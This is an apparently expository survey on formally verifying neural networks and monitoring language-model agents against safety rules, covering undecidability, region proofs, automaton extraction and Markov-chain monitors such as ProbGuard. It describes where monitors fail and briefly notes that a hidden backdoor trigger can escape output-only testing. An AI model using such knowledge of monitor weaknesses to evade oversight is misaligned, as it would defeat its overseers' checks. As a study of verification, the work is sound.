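1. Take any program and input. A construction by Siegelmann and Sontag turns them into a recurrent network that runs the program. One hidden number can store a whole stack of bits as the digits of a fraction in base 4, and two stacks are enough to run any program.
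2. One hidden unit stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 if it stops.
3. At each step, the network can either write the letter a or end the word. While the hidden unit is 0, both have a probability of 1/2. If it becomes 1, the probability of a rises to 2/3.
4. Compare this network with a PDFA that has a single state and always gives both options a probability of 1/2.

The network and the PDFA are equivalent exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two kinds of model either, because a distance is zero only when the models are equivalent. Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network gives a weight above some threshold to at least one word that a given DFA accepts. This result is closer to a safety check, since the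 DFA could describe the forbidden words.

For networks that accept or reject words, Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network accepts at least one word. This is the special case of a safety check in which every word is forbidden. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of bit strings, whether some sequence of these pairs produces the same string when the first strings are joined as when the second strings are joined.

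Bollig turns each such list into an automaton that picks its next state at random as it reads. If x and y are the two joined strings, read as binary fractions, the automaton accepts with probability p = (1 + x − y)/2, which is 1/2 when the strings match. A ReLU network can simulate the automaton by storing the probability of each state in a hidden unit. To turn the exact match into a threshold, Bollig uses p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only when p is 1/2. The network can then accept a word only if Post's problem has a solution.

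### What finite precision changes

Both proofs need hidden values with unlimited digits, which real hardware doesn't have. In one of Bollig's exercises, the question becomes decidable if the hidden units can output only 0 or 1. A network of n such units has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so an algorithm can explore them all. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of bits. A recurrent network on a real computer is therefore a DFA, and in principle a product search could check whether it obeys any given regular rule.

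A 100-unit network has 2³²⁰⁰ possible hidden states, which is far too many to list in practice. Checking only short words is still hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera considered whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c in the probability they give to some word of up to a certain length. This question is NP-hard, even for a network with two hidden units and only 2 bits for each weight and hidden value.

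They also found that an algorithm can determine, without a length limit, whether any word's probability differs by more than c between the two models, provided that the network's word probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm checks words until those left over have a total probability below c in both models, at which point none of the remaining words can differ by more than c. But almost every long session has a tiny probability, so a network could pass this test and still break the rule in many individually unlikely sessions.

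### A proof by regions

A proof can avoid listing hidden states by dealing with whole regions of them at once. Suppose H is an automaton that obeys the rule, and assign a region P(q) of the hidden space to each state q of H. The proof then has to establish three facts:

- The network's initial vector lies in the region of H's initial state.
- If a letter takes H from q to r, it takes every vector in P(q) to a vector in P(r).
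- At every vector in P(q), the network gives the same answer as H does in q.

Together these conditions show by induction that the network and H agree on every word. The initial vector is in the right region, and each letter keeps the network in the region of H's current state. The number of checks is the number of states times the number of letters, regardless of word length. For a safety rule, the network's answer needs to match H's only where H refuses, since the network may be stricter than H.

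The region-based extraction methods described earlier tested only one vector from each region. A proof has to cover every vector in each region, including those no test has reached.

Take a guard whose hidden state is a single number h, which starts at −1. After each letter, the new value is

h′ = tanh(4h + u), where u is 8 for c, −8 for d and 0 for o.

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At each d, the guard allows the deletion if h is positive just before the d. Let the region for "unconfirmed" (U) be [−1, −0.9] and the region for "confirmed" (C) be [0.9, 1]. Since tanh always increases, it is enough to calculate the two ends of each region:

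| Region before | Letter | 4h + u | New value of h | Region after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | c | 4 to 4.4 | 0.9993 to 0.9997 | C |
| U | d | −12 to −11.6 | below −0.9999 | U |
| U | o | −4 to −3.6 | −0.9993 to −0.9985 | U |
| C | c | 11.6 to 12 | above 0.9999 | C |
| C | d | −4.4 to −4 | −0.9997 to −0.9993 | U |
| C | o | 3.6 to 4 | 0.9985 to 0.9993 | C |

Every result lies inside the region that the deletion rule requires. In sessions of any length, the guard therefore allows a deletion exactly when a confirmation has occurred since the previous d. There is no region for "violated" because the guard refuses every unconfirmed deletion and stays in U.

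### A guard that forgets

Now replace 4h with 0.5h, and let u be 0.1 for o instead of 0. The other two values of u stay the same. If a session begins with several o's, the hidden state runs

−1, −0.380, −0.090, +0.055.

After three o's the state is positive, so the guard allows the deletion in "oood" without confirmation. It handles all 40 words of up to three letters correctly, and "oood" is its only error among the 81 four-letter words.

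The region check fails on the first o, which takes [−1, −0.9] to [−0.380, −0.336]. Two more o's take this interval to [−0.090, −0.068] and then to [0.055, 0.066]. Every number in the last interval is positive, so the failed proof has led to a real violation. A larger region would not have helped, because an o takes any negative upper end b to a value above b, so the state can always leave the region.

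A smaller error takes longer to show. If u is one millionth for o, the state first becomes positive after 19 o's, so the shortest violation has 20 letters. A uniform random test would almost certainly miss it, but the region check still fails on the first o.

If u is exactly 0 for o and the weight is still 0.5, the rule holds again. An o roughly halves the state but never changes its sign, so the negative and positive numbers can serve as the two regions. However, this proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, the state rounds to 0 after about 150 o's, and the guard then blocks a deletion that the user confirmed, which is a safe error but one the proof had ruled out.

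Professional verification tools have the same problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the software that runs a network rounds its results. The organisers of this annual competition ran every reported violation in one fixed software environment to check whether it was real, but the result for a violation very close to the boundary could differ in another environment.

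A proof with a wide margin largely avoids this. In the first guard, the tightest case maps 0.9 to 0.9985, so an error of up to 0.09 at every step would still leave the state inside its region.

### Finding the regions

Regions are easy to guess when the hidden state is one number, but not when it is a vector of 100 numbers. Extraction can supply candidates. One could run the network on many words, collect the vectors that correspond to each state of the extracted automaton, and draw a box around each group. A verifier then tries to prove that each letter takes every box into the box for the automaton's next state. We don't need to know in advance that the automaton is correct, because the proof will fail if it is wrong.

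If a letter takes a box partly into one region and partly into another, the prover can draw an arrow to each. The resulting automaton is an over-approximation: it includes everything the network can do and perhaps more. If a product search finds no violation in it, the network obeys the rule. If the search finds a violation that the network cannot produce, that violation shows where to split a region.

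Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, find such bounds automatically. An inductive invariant is a statement that holds at the start and continues to hold after every step. In their example, a network with one memory unit adds each input, a number between −3 and 3, to its memory and replaces any negative total with 0. The claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the memory is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. This holds at step 1, when the memory is 0, and each step adds at most 3, so the output is at most 15 after five steps.

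To find an invariant, their program tries bounds of this form, loosening any that are too tight to prove and tightening any that are too loose to establish the claim. In each attempt, it treats the memory as an extra input that can take any value within the bound, so a verifier has to check only one step of the network at a time.

The older alternative, unrolling, makes one copy of the network for every time step and verifies the copies together as one large network. The result is complete up to the chosen number of steps but doesn't cover longer runs. For the guard that forgets, a three-step check would correctly report no violation. The computation also grows quickly as steps are added. On one small network, a question about 180 steps took 2.5 seconds with the method of Jacoby and colleagues, while a program based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

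They then tried their method on six networks of about 220 neurons that recognise speakers by voice. They checked whether small changes to the input could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first after 2 to 20 steps. In 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), the method proved that they could not. In the other 931, either the network was vulnerable or the bounds were too loose to tell. The method succeeded less often with longer inputs, because the bounds widen at every step even when the actual values hardly change.

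Bounds that depend only on time would not work for the deletion guard. After ten letters, its state may be close to −1 or close to 1, depending on whether there is a confirmation to use. Any interval that contains both values includes positive numbers, so it is too wide to prove that the guard refuses an unconfirmed deletion. The proof needs a separate bound for each state of the rule, and an extracted automaton provides those states.

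### What current verifiers can handle

Each check in a region proof concerns a single step, so it is a question about a feed-forward network, which processes one input without any memory. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always answer such a question, although the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bollig explains that for networks with smooth functions such as tanh, it is unknown whether any algorithm can decide every statement in his specification language. Practical tools instead calculate upper and lower bounds for these functions. A proof from such bounds is valid, but the bounds are sometimes too loose to give an answer.

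*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of benchmark problems for these tools, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some tasks for the largest network allow only a single pixel of an image to change.

Two transformers for classifying images were much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The question was whether changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 could alter the classification.

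The 2025 overview includes no recurrent networks, although several of the competing tools support them. A simple recurrent network with 100 units has about 10,000 recurrent weights, which is small by the competition's standards, so checking one step of it should be feasible. It could still be difficult because the regions may be much wider than a change of 1/255, and wider regions give looser bounds.

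Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one of its benchmarks is designed to expose wrong proofs. For a safety-critical rule, repeating each check with an independent tool would make sense.

Writing a new verifier has become much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code.

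### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

A region proof relies on a hidden state that determines what the network does next. A transformer has no such state of fixed size, so the induction doesn't carry over directly. One alternative is to work out how a transformer does its task and turn that explanation into a proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for one-layer transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks, which were 99.92% accurate on average. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with how many numbers the network reads.

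They found that the networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This explanation makes it possible to group inputs together and check each group once. Wherever the explanation leaves part of the network's behaviour open, the proof assumes the worst. The table gives the average accuracy that three kinds of proof established for the same networks:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved |
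|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proofs that need less computation lose accuracy because of small irregularities in the weights that the explanation does not cover. Each has little effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues see this accumulation of errors as a main obstacle to short proofs.

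It is an even greater obstacle for a safety rule. A proof of 95.3% accuracy still allows the network to be wrong on up to 4.7% of inputs, and those mistakes could include the kind the rule forbids. To prove that one of these networks never makes a particular mistake, the bound would have to rule out even a single bad input among 16.8 million.

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity across many layers into separate features. The method gives meaningful bounds for some individual layers of a language model with 33 million parameters. For the whole model, the errors are so large that the bound is uninformative about its performance.

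Other researchers try to prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to test whether a circuit, the part of a transformer responsible for some behaviour, makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in a stated range. If the program were an automaton, a successful test would prove that it matches the circuit on that range. A guarantee for the full model would also require a proof that the rest of the network can't interfere.

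*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves under small input changes, for up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. It does not cover replacing one token with another, which is the kind of change that matters for a rule about c, d and o. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that work based on proofs and verification is still limited to small models because both are hard to scale to modern transformers.

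### Running the automaton instead

A developer can also avoid proving anything about the network by deploying the extracted automaton in its place. The first link of the guarantee, L(R) ⊆ L(H), is then unnecessary, because H is the deployed controller. The product search becomes an exact check of that controller, provided the software follows the automaton's table correctly.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu developed this approach for agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. They train a recurrent network to choose actions, extract a finite-state controller from it, and combine the controller with a finite model of the environment. A model checker then checks whether the combination meets its specification. If it doesn't, they use the result to give the controller more memory or to retrain the network. The guarantee covers the extracted controller but depends on the model of the environment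 being right.

The controller may perform worse than the network it came from, as Koul and colleagues' policies with discrete codes did on two Atari games. On tasks with a small exact solution, the automaton can perform better than the network, as it did for Omlin and Giles and for Sun and colleagues. A developer can measure any loss in performance before deployment, which is easier than proving that a rare violation never occurs.

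If the deletion guard receives its events as the letters c, d and o, a table with two states can replace it. The table would refuse every unconfirmed deletion in a session of any length. But another component must still turn the user's replies into those letters, and a neural network is useful for this. Nobody can prove that component correct without a precise definition of what counts as a confirmation. Bollig similarly argues that anyone who could define a dog precisely enough for a proof would probably not need a neural network to recognise one in a picture.

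## What limits the size of what can be extracted?

Most automata that match their networks almost perfectly have at most a few dozen states and an alphabet of a handful of letters. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and may keep track of many facts at once. Extraction takes more computation when the alphabet is larger, the behaviour needs more states, the words that distinguish those states are rarer, or the network makes more mistakes.

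### The alphabet

L* must determine where every letter leads from every state, so its table needs about one row for each pair of state and letter, and up to one column per state to tell the rows apart. For n states and k letters, that is about k × n² membership queries. With fifty states, the three letters of the deletion example require 7,500 queries, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 250 million, which would take 29 days at 100 queries a second.

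The number of transitions limits how much a better algorithm can help. A DFA with 50 states and an alphabet of 100,000 tokens has 5 million transitions, and a learner that assumes nothing about the tokens has to test each one at least once.

Long counterexamples increase the number of queries. Angluin's original version adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table, so in the deletion example a word of 1,000 letters can add 3,000 rows, which take 150,000 queries to fill if the table has 50 columns. The version that Weiss and colleagues describe adds a single new ending instead.

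Learning from a fixed list of examples avoids queries but can still be slow. Ginn and colleagues compared their transducers with those from OSTIA, a classical algorithm that merges the states of a prefix tree. Even their optimised version of OSTIA could take nearly 100 days on a large dataset, so they stopped the merging after one day.

### State explosion

Suppose the deletion guard covers 20 files, and each file needs its own confirmation. Any combination of files may have a confirmation pending, so a DFA for this rule needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states, plus one for a violation. Each additional file doubles the number of combinations. A better learning algorithm can't avoid this, because the smallest correct DFA is that large.

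With a separate c and d for each file and one o, the alphabet has 41 letters, and the formula gives about 45 trillion queries. This is an overestimate here, since 21 well-chosen endings (the empty word and one deletion per file) are enough to tell all the states apart. But the table would still have about 900 million cells.

### Words that are hard to find

L* can add a state only after it finds a word that separates that state from the others. Suppose a network changes its behaviour after one particular sequence of three tokens, as a network with a hidden backdoor might. The DFA needs only a few extra states to represent this, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ sequences of length three. A tester who sees only the outputs cannot rule out such a trigger without trying them all.

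Hidden vectors can shorten the search. For the GRU trained on balanced parentheses, they cut the time to find the first nested counterexample from 32.6 seconds to 1.2. But they don't guarantee that the search will find every trigger.

### Mistakes become states

If a guard follows the deletion rule except on one 12-letter word, its DFA needs 16 states instead of three. Each of the word's 13 prefixes, counting the empty word and the word itself, has a continuation on which the guard gives the wrong answer, so by the Myhill–Nerode test each prefix needs its own state. If the guard were wrong on a random 1% of all 12-letter words, the DFA would need thousands of states.

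Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings without an error. Using their extraction method, they soon found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. A correct DFA for the addresses needs about a dozen states. After 178 seconds, L* produced a DFA with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and it did not complete another within the 400-second time limit.

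The extra states reflect the network's own behaviour, not mistakes in the extraction. Adriaensen and Maene found that when a transformer had generalised badly and the extraction ran out of time, the large extracted machine described the transformer slightly better than the small target machine did. For a safety check, it is therefore safer to reduce these states by training the network better than by filtering them out.

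### Why hidden size matters only sometimes

The grid method fails on large networks because every extra neuron multiplies the number of regions. A method that only queries the network doesn't use the hidden vector, so a larger network just makes each query slower. Weiss and colleagues' partition uses the vectors, but the number of regions doesn't grow with their length. The largest automaton from their nine GRUs, with 155 states, came from one of the smallest networks. Hidden size matters more for the region proofs described earlier, which must bound every unit at once.

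Hidden size also says little about how many states to expect. Twenty units that are each on or off can store the million combinations in the file example. At the other extreme, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, use one dimension per state. They show how to write any Moore machine as a state-space model, a recurrent model with a linear update:

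x(t+1) = A x(t) + B μ(t).

The vector x has a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, and A leaves it unchanged. The input μ encodes the current state together with the incoming letter, and the matching column of B removes the old state and adds the new one. For 50 states and 100,000 tokens, B has 250 million entries, which is also the number of queries L* would need. The construction also needs something outside the linear update to combine the state with the letter.

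Fishell and colleagues trained state-space models from random starting weights to imitate finite-state controllers. The models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata-learning algorithms and did not learn the state structure. On a harder task that required unlimited counting, models that started from a learned automaton trained two to five times faster than randomly initialised ones. A developer could begin with a known automaton instead of extracting one after training. But further training changes the model, so the developer would still have to test whether the automaton still describes it.

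### Automata for ordinary sentences

*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) argues that exact learning does not scale to natural language, and instead builds the automaton from recorded runs of the network. The extended version, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tests the approach on two LSTMs, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia.

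The extraction method records the LSTM's output probabilities after every word and groups them with k-means, using 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments. Each word then gets a matrix that shows how often that word moved the LSTM from one cluster to another. Multiplying the matrices for the words in a sentence gives the weighted automaton's prediction.

Most words are rare, which makes their matrices hard to fill in. The news data contains 205,927 words in total but 20,317 different ones, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about half of these occur no more than about twice. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix, leaving at least 38 without data. The table shows how often the automaton predicted the same label as the LSTM after each improvement in how they handled these rows.

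| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill missing rows with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Treat every next cluster as equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar clusters, or stay in the same one | 80% | 91% |
| Also make staying more likely for every word | 82% | 92% |
| Also add sentences with synonyms and unknown words | 84% | 94% |

The final versions took 85 and 315 seconds, including evaluation, so the method can easily handle a vocabulary too large for L*. However, many of the transitions are guesses. If a rare word such as "rescind" cancels a confirmation, a guessed row for that word will probably leave the automaton close to its previous state, whatever the network does.

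Grouping states only by their current output can also merge states that a safety rule has to keep apart. The deletion guard accepts both the empty word and "c", so its output can be the same after both, and this method could merge the unconfirmed and confirmed states.

### The largest automata so far

The largest alphabet in the table below is infinite, because the automata that Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extracted in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* read real numbers. The TAYSIR entries come from the 2023 competition, where the numbers of states were among the highest reported.

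| Year | Source | Network | Alphabet | States | Agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Weiss and colleagues | GRU, 500 units | 3 letters | 10 | at least 99.9% |
| 2018 | Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | 38 characters | 134 | near chance |
| 2023 | TAYSIR winner | Recurrent | 4 symbols | 7,708 | 92.5% |
| 2023 | TAYSIR runner-up | Recurrent | 4 symbols | 38,400 | 91.6% |
| 2023 | TAYSIR winner | Recurrent | Protein sequences | about 500 | 99.2% |
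| 2023 | Wei and colleagues | LSTM | 20,317 words | 40 | 84% |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | BERT, vectors of 32 numbers | 2 symbols | about 30 | 69% to 97% |
| 2024 | Adriaensen and Maene | Transformer, vectors of 16 numbers | 2 symbols | up to 4, more after time-outs | 50% to 100% |
| 2025 | Slimi and colleagues | Simple recurrent | Numbers from −10 to 10 | up to 4 | 100% |
| 2026 | Ginn and colleagues | Simple recurrent | Letters and grammatical tags | 280 | not measured |
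| 2026 | da Silva and Yovine | Transformer | 2 brackets | 53 | passed a PAC test with ε = 5% |

More states did not mean a better description, as the automaton with 38,400 states agreed with its network slightly less often than the one with 7,708 did. A full description of a language model would probably require a vocabulary of thousands of words, hundreds of states and near-perfect agreement, and none of these cases combines all three. The work from 2025 and 2026 extends extraction to other alphabets and kinds of machine, but its automata are smaller than the largest from 2023.

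### Transitions that cover many symbols

Slimi and colleagues keep the number of transitions finite by dividing the inputs into classes beforehand, such as negative and non-negative numbers. They label each transition with the smallest interval that covers the values recorded for it, so 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.39 give the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Their algorithm then merges states with similar hidden vectors, much as Merrill and Tsilivis did. On numerical versions of the seven Tomita languages, it took a few seconds and produced automata that agreed with the networks they came from on every test.

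Sorting 100,000 tokens into three classes in the same way would reduce the 250 million queries to 7,500, but it would hide any differences between tokens in the same class. If the network gives different answers to two recorded sequences whose tokens belong to the same classes in the same order, the classes are too coarse. This test works only if the recordings include such a pair. One token that the network treats as a confirmation could go unnoticed among 30,000 harmless ones. Testing every token in each of 50 states would find it if the states were right, but would take 5 million queries.

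### More compact machines

An alternating automaton can follow several paths at once. Some of its states accept if any path succeeds, and others only if all of them do. For the 20 files, a start state could branch into one three-state machine per file and accept only if they all accept. This takes 61 states instead of more than a million.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata*, builds a network with one neuron per state. A neuron with d incoming connections switches on if any of them is active when its threshold is 0.5, and only if all of them are active when its threshold is d − 0.5. According to Dhayalkar, n such neurons can represent languages that would need 2ⁿ states in an automaton with only the "any" kind of state. In controlled experiments, training recovered the correct automata from labelled examples. However, this network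 has the structure of an automaton from the start, so these results don't show how to extract a compact machine from an ordinary LSTM or transformer.

More compact automata can also take more work to check. A search can quickly decide whether a DFA accepts any word, but known algorithms can take exponential time to do this for an alternating automaton. Reviewing also becomes harder, because a regular language has only one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states, but can have several smallest alternating automata. Two extractions from the same network may therefore look quite different.

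### Several small machines

Adriaensen and Maene used a special case of an algorithm for learning product Moore machines, which give several outputs at once. A learner can build a small machine for each output instead of one large machine for all. If the guard gives a separate answer for each of the 20 files, learning 20 machines, each with three states and 41 letters, takes about 7,400 queries in total by the formula above.

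Each machine has to read the events for every file. If each machine read only its own file's events, the total would fall to 540 queries, but the extraction would miss a guard that accepts a confirmation for one file as permission to delete another. A rule that links the files, such as a limit on how many confirmations may be pending, requires combining the machines again, and the product can have a million states.

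### One rule at a time

An automaton used to check a single rule needs to describe only part of the network's behaviour. Property-directed verification finished with 26 states on average, compared with 319 for full extraction. The smaller automaton may be wrong about the rest of the network's behaviour, so checking a new rule requires a new search.

The size of an extracted automaton can depend on which words the algorithm leaves out. Da Silva and Yovine extracted automata from a transformer trained on balanced brackets. When their algorithm queried the transformer only on well-formed words, it needed 136 queries and found a two-state automaton for exactly the intended language. When it also queried badly nested words, it needed 13,594 queries and found 53 states, because the transformer accepted the word in 9,535 of 12,001 such tests. The small automaton was right about the well-formed words,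 but the badly nested words are the ones that matter for a safety check.

A tester checking the deletion guard can safely leave out words that continue after the first violation, but has to keep the words that end there. If the guard allows every deletion in a word that continues, it also allows every deletion in the shorter word that ends at the violation.

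## Which safety rules for language-model agents can be checked this way?

A language model's vocabulary is too large for the methods described so far, but an agent built on the model performs far fewer kinds of action. The agent works in a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, reads the result and chooses the next call. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) needed only 6 to 42 symbols to label the steps in each of twelve public collections of agent runs. Recent work therefore models the sequence of actions and results instead of the network's response to every token.

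The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Record many runs of the agent. Each recording is a trace.
2. Map every event to a symbol, or every situation to a short list of facts. This mapping is the abstraction function.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.
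4. Calculate the probability that a run of the chain breaks a given rule.

The chain resembles the probabilistic automata that researchers extract from language models, but it is harder to test because testers cannot choose the agent's actions, whereas L* can run a network on any word. A tester who finds a forbidden path in the chain has to recreate the situation, perhaps many times, to see whether the agent takes that path.

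### A chain over hand-picked facts

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, since revised) uses a chain to warn that an agent is heading for a violation. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert picks the relevant facts, which here are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one state, so three facts give at most eight.

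They estimate the probability of moving from state s to state t as

P(s → t) = (n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s)).

Here n(s, t) is the number of recorded moves from s to t, n(s) is the total number of recorded moves from s, and k(s) is the number of moves from s that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 keeps a move from getting probability zero just because no recording contains it.

Add-one smoothing can also assign risk to a violation that was never recorded. Suppose a deletion agent made 100 recorded moves from the unconfirmed state, none of them a deletion, and four kinds of move are possible there. The chain still gives an unconfirmed deletion a probability of 1/104, or about 1%. In the earlier two-state example, a probability of about 1% led to a 7% risk per session.

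While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Some rules have deadlines, such as a traffic law that gives a car ten seconds to move off after the light turns green. For these, Wang and colleagues combine the chain with a small automaton that counts down the remaining time, much as the product search combines two DFAs.

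### What ProbGuard guarantees

The guarantee has the form

Pr(|P_M̂(ψ) − P_M(ψ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

M is the true Markov chain of the agent's behaviour, M̂ is the learned one, and P(ψ) is the probability that a run obeys the rule ψ. The outer probability is over the random sample of recorded runs. This bound limits the error in the estimated probability that a run obeys ψ, whereas the PAC bounds for extracted DFAs limit how often the automaton and the network disagree.

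Wang and colleagues calculate how much data is needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. At that setting, an agent could break the rule in one run out of ten while its chain put the risk at zero. By their formula, reducing ε to 0.001 would require about 100 to 10,000 times as many visits to each state, depending on how evenly the state's transitions are split.

Even the loose setting requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. In driving, tiny errors in single transitions can change the long-run risk so much that this version of the bound is impractical. Leaving out the added 1 reduces the driving requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but the guarantee then covers only the rule that the monitor checks, and the chain gives every unrecorded move a probability of zero. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so none of the tested chains had the guarantee.

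### How well the warnings worked

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. In all seven scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor gave a warning first. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because the monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe run.

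The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Response when the estimate falls below θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but mostly by keeping the agent from finishing its tasks. About 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. Warning the agent worked much better, but it's not clear how much of this improvement comes from the chain because Wang and colleagues don't report results for a fixed safety reminder.

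The expert's choice of facts seems to matter a great deal. Cho and colleagues rebuilt the method for five sets of coding and customer-service runs, where nobody had written such facts, and used the last action as the state. They measured how well the risk estimates ranked failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rebuilt method averaged 0.641, and their own averaged 0.817. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and they measured task failures rather than safety violations, but a low score is to be expected if the last action is a poor indicator of danger.

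### Letting a language model choose the symbols

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, replace the expert with a language model. They recorded an agent looking for security weaknesses in 12 deliberately vulnerable test machines, with 20 runs per machine and at most 20 steps per run. For each machine, a language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and their results, merged categories that meant the same thing, and labelled every step with an action category and a result category.

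They learned a chain for each machine with Alergia, an algorithm from 1994. It arranges the traces in a prefix tree and merges states that have the same label and similar futures. Suppose a certain event follows f₁ of n₁ visits to one state and f₂ of n₂ visits to another. In its standard form, Alergia keeps the states apart if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where a smaller α makes it merge more readily. It also compares the states that follow. Two situations with the same label can therefore become separate states, which lets the chain remember earlier events that the label leaves out.

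With 20 traces, this memory is weak. If α is 0.05 and each state has ten visits, the two frequencies must differ by more than 0.86 for the test to keep the states separate. Suppose an agent deletes a file in eight of ten cases when a confirmation is pending and in none of ten when it isn't, and the labels don't record the confirmation. The test would merge the two states, and the chain would show unconfirmed deletions that never happened. Separating a state where an event follows 1% of the time from one where it never follows would take about 74,000 visits to each.

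The chains were still informative about common behaviour. On one machine, the agent often produced malformed commands at the same point in its search. After finding the decisive information, it acted on it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. All 20 recorded paths on that machine ended in success, but this is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. With step-by-step suggestions from the chains, a smaller language model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs across the 12 machines, up from 1 of 60 without them.

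Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced two of the chains, which had 57 and 41 states, to seven states each to explain the agent's strategy. In one of the reduced chains, merging states obscured a step that mattered for success. The researchers did not check any chain against a safety rule and left formal verification to future work.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. They class only ProbGuard as probabilistic monitoring, and rate the evidence for its early warnings "Very Low", their lowest rating, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. They also say that PAC guarantees bound the accuracy of its warnings, which was not true of the chains in the experiments. ATLAS appeared after their search. It would fit best in their scheme under post-hoc analysis, which can help with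 an audit but cannot prevent harm during a run.

### From the chain back to the agent

These methods don't verify the abstraction function. If it labels "sure, I suppose" as a confirmation, the chain records a confirmed deletion, and no later check can detect the mistake. If a language model merges "delete" and "edit" into "change file", it removes the symbol that the deletion rule needs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a bad choice of facts.

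Detector errors are easier to deal with when their rates are known. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation when detectors, such as one for personal data, sometimes fail. The bound holds however the failures are correlated. This matters because two detectors that each miss 5% of cases both miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but up to 5% if they fail on the same inputs.

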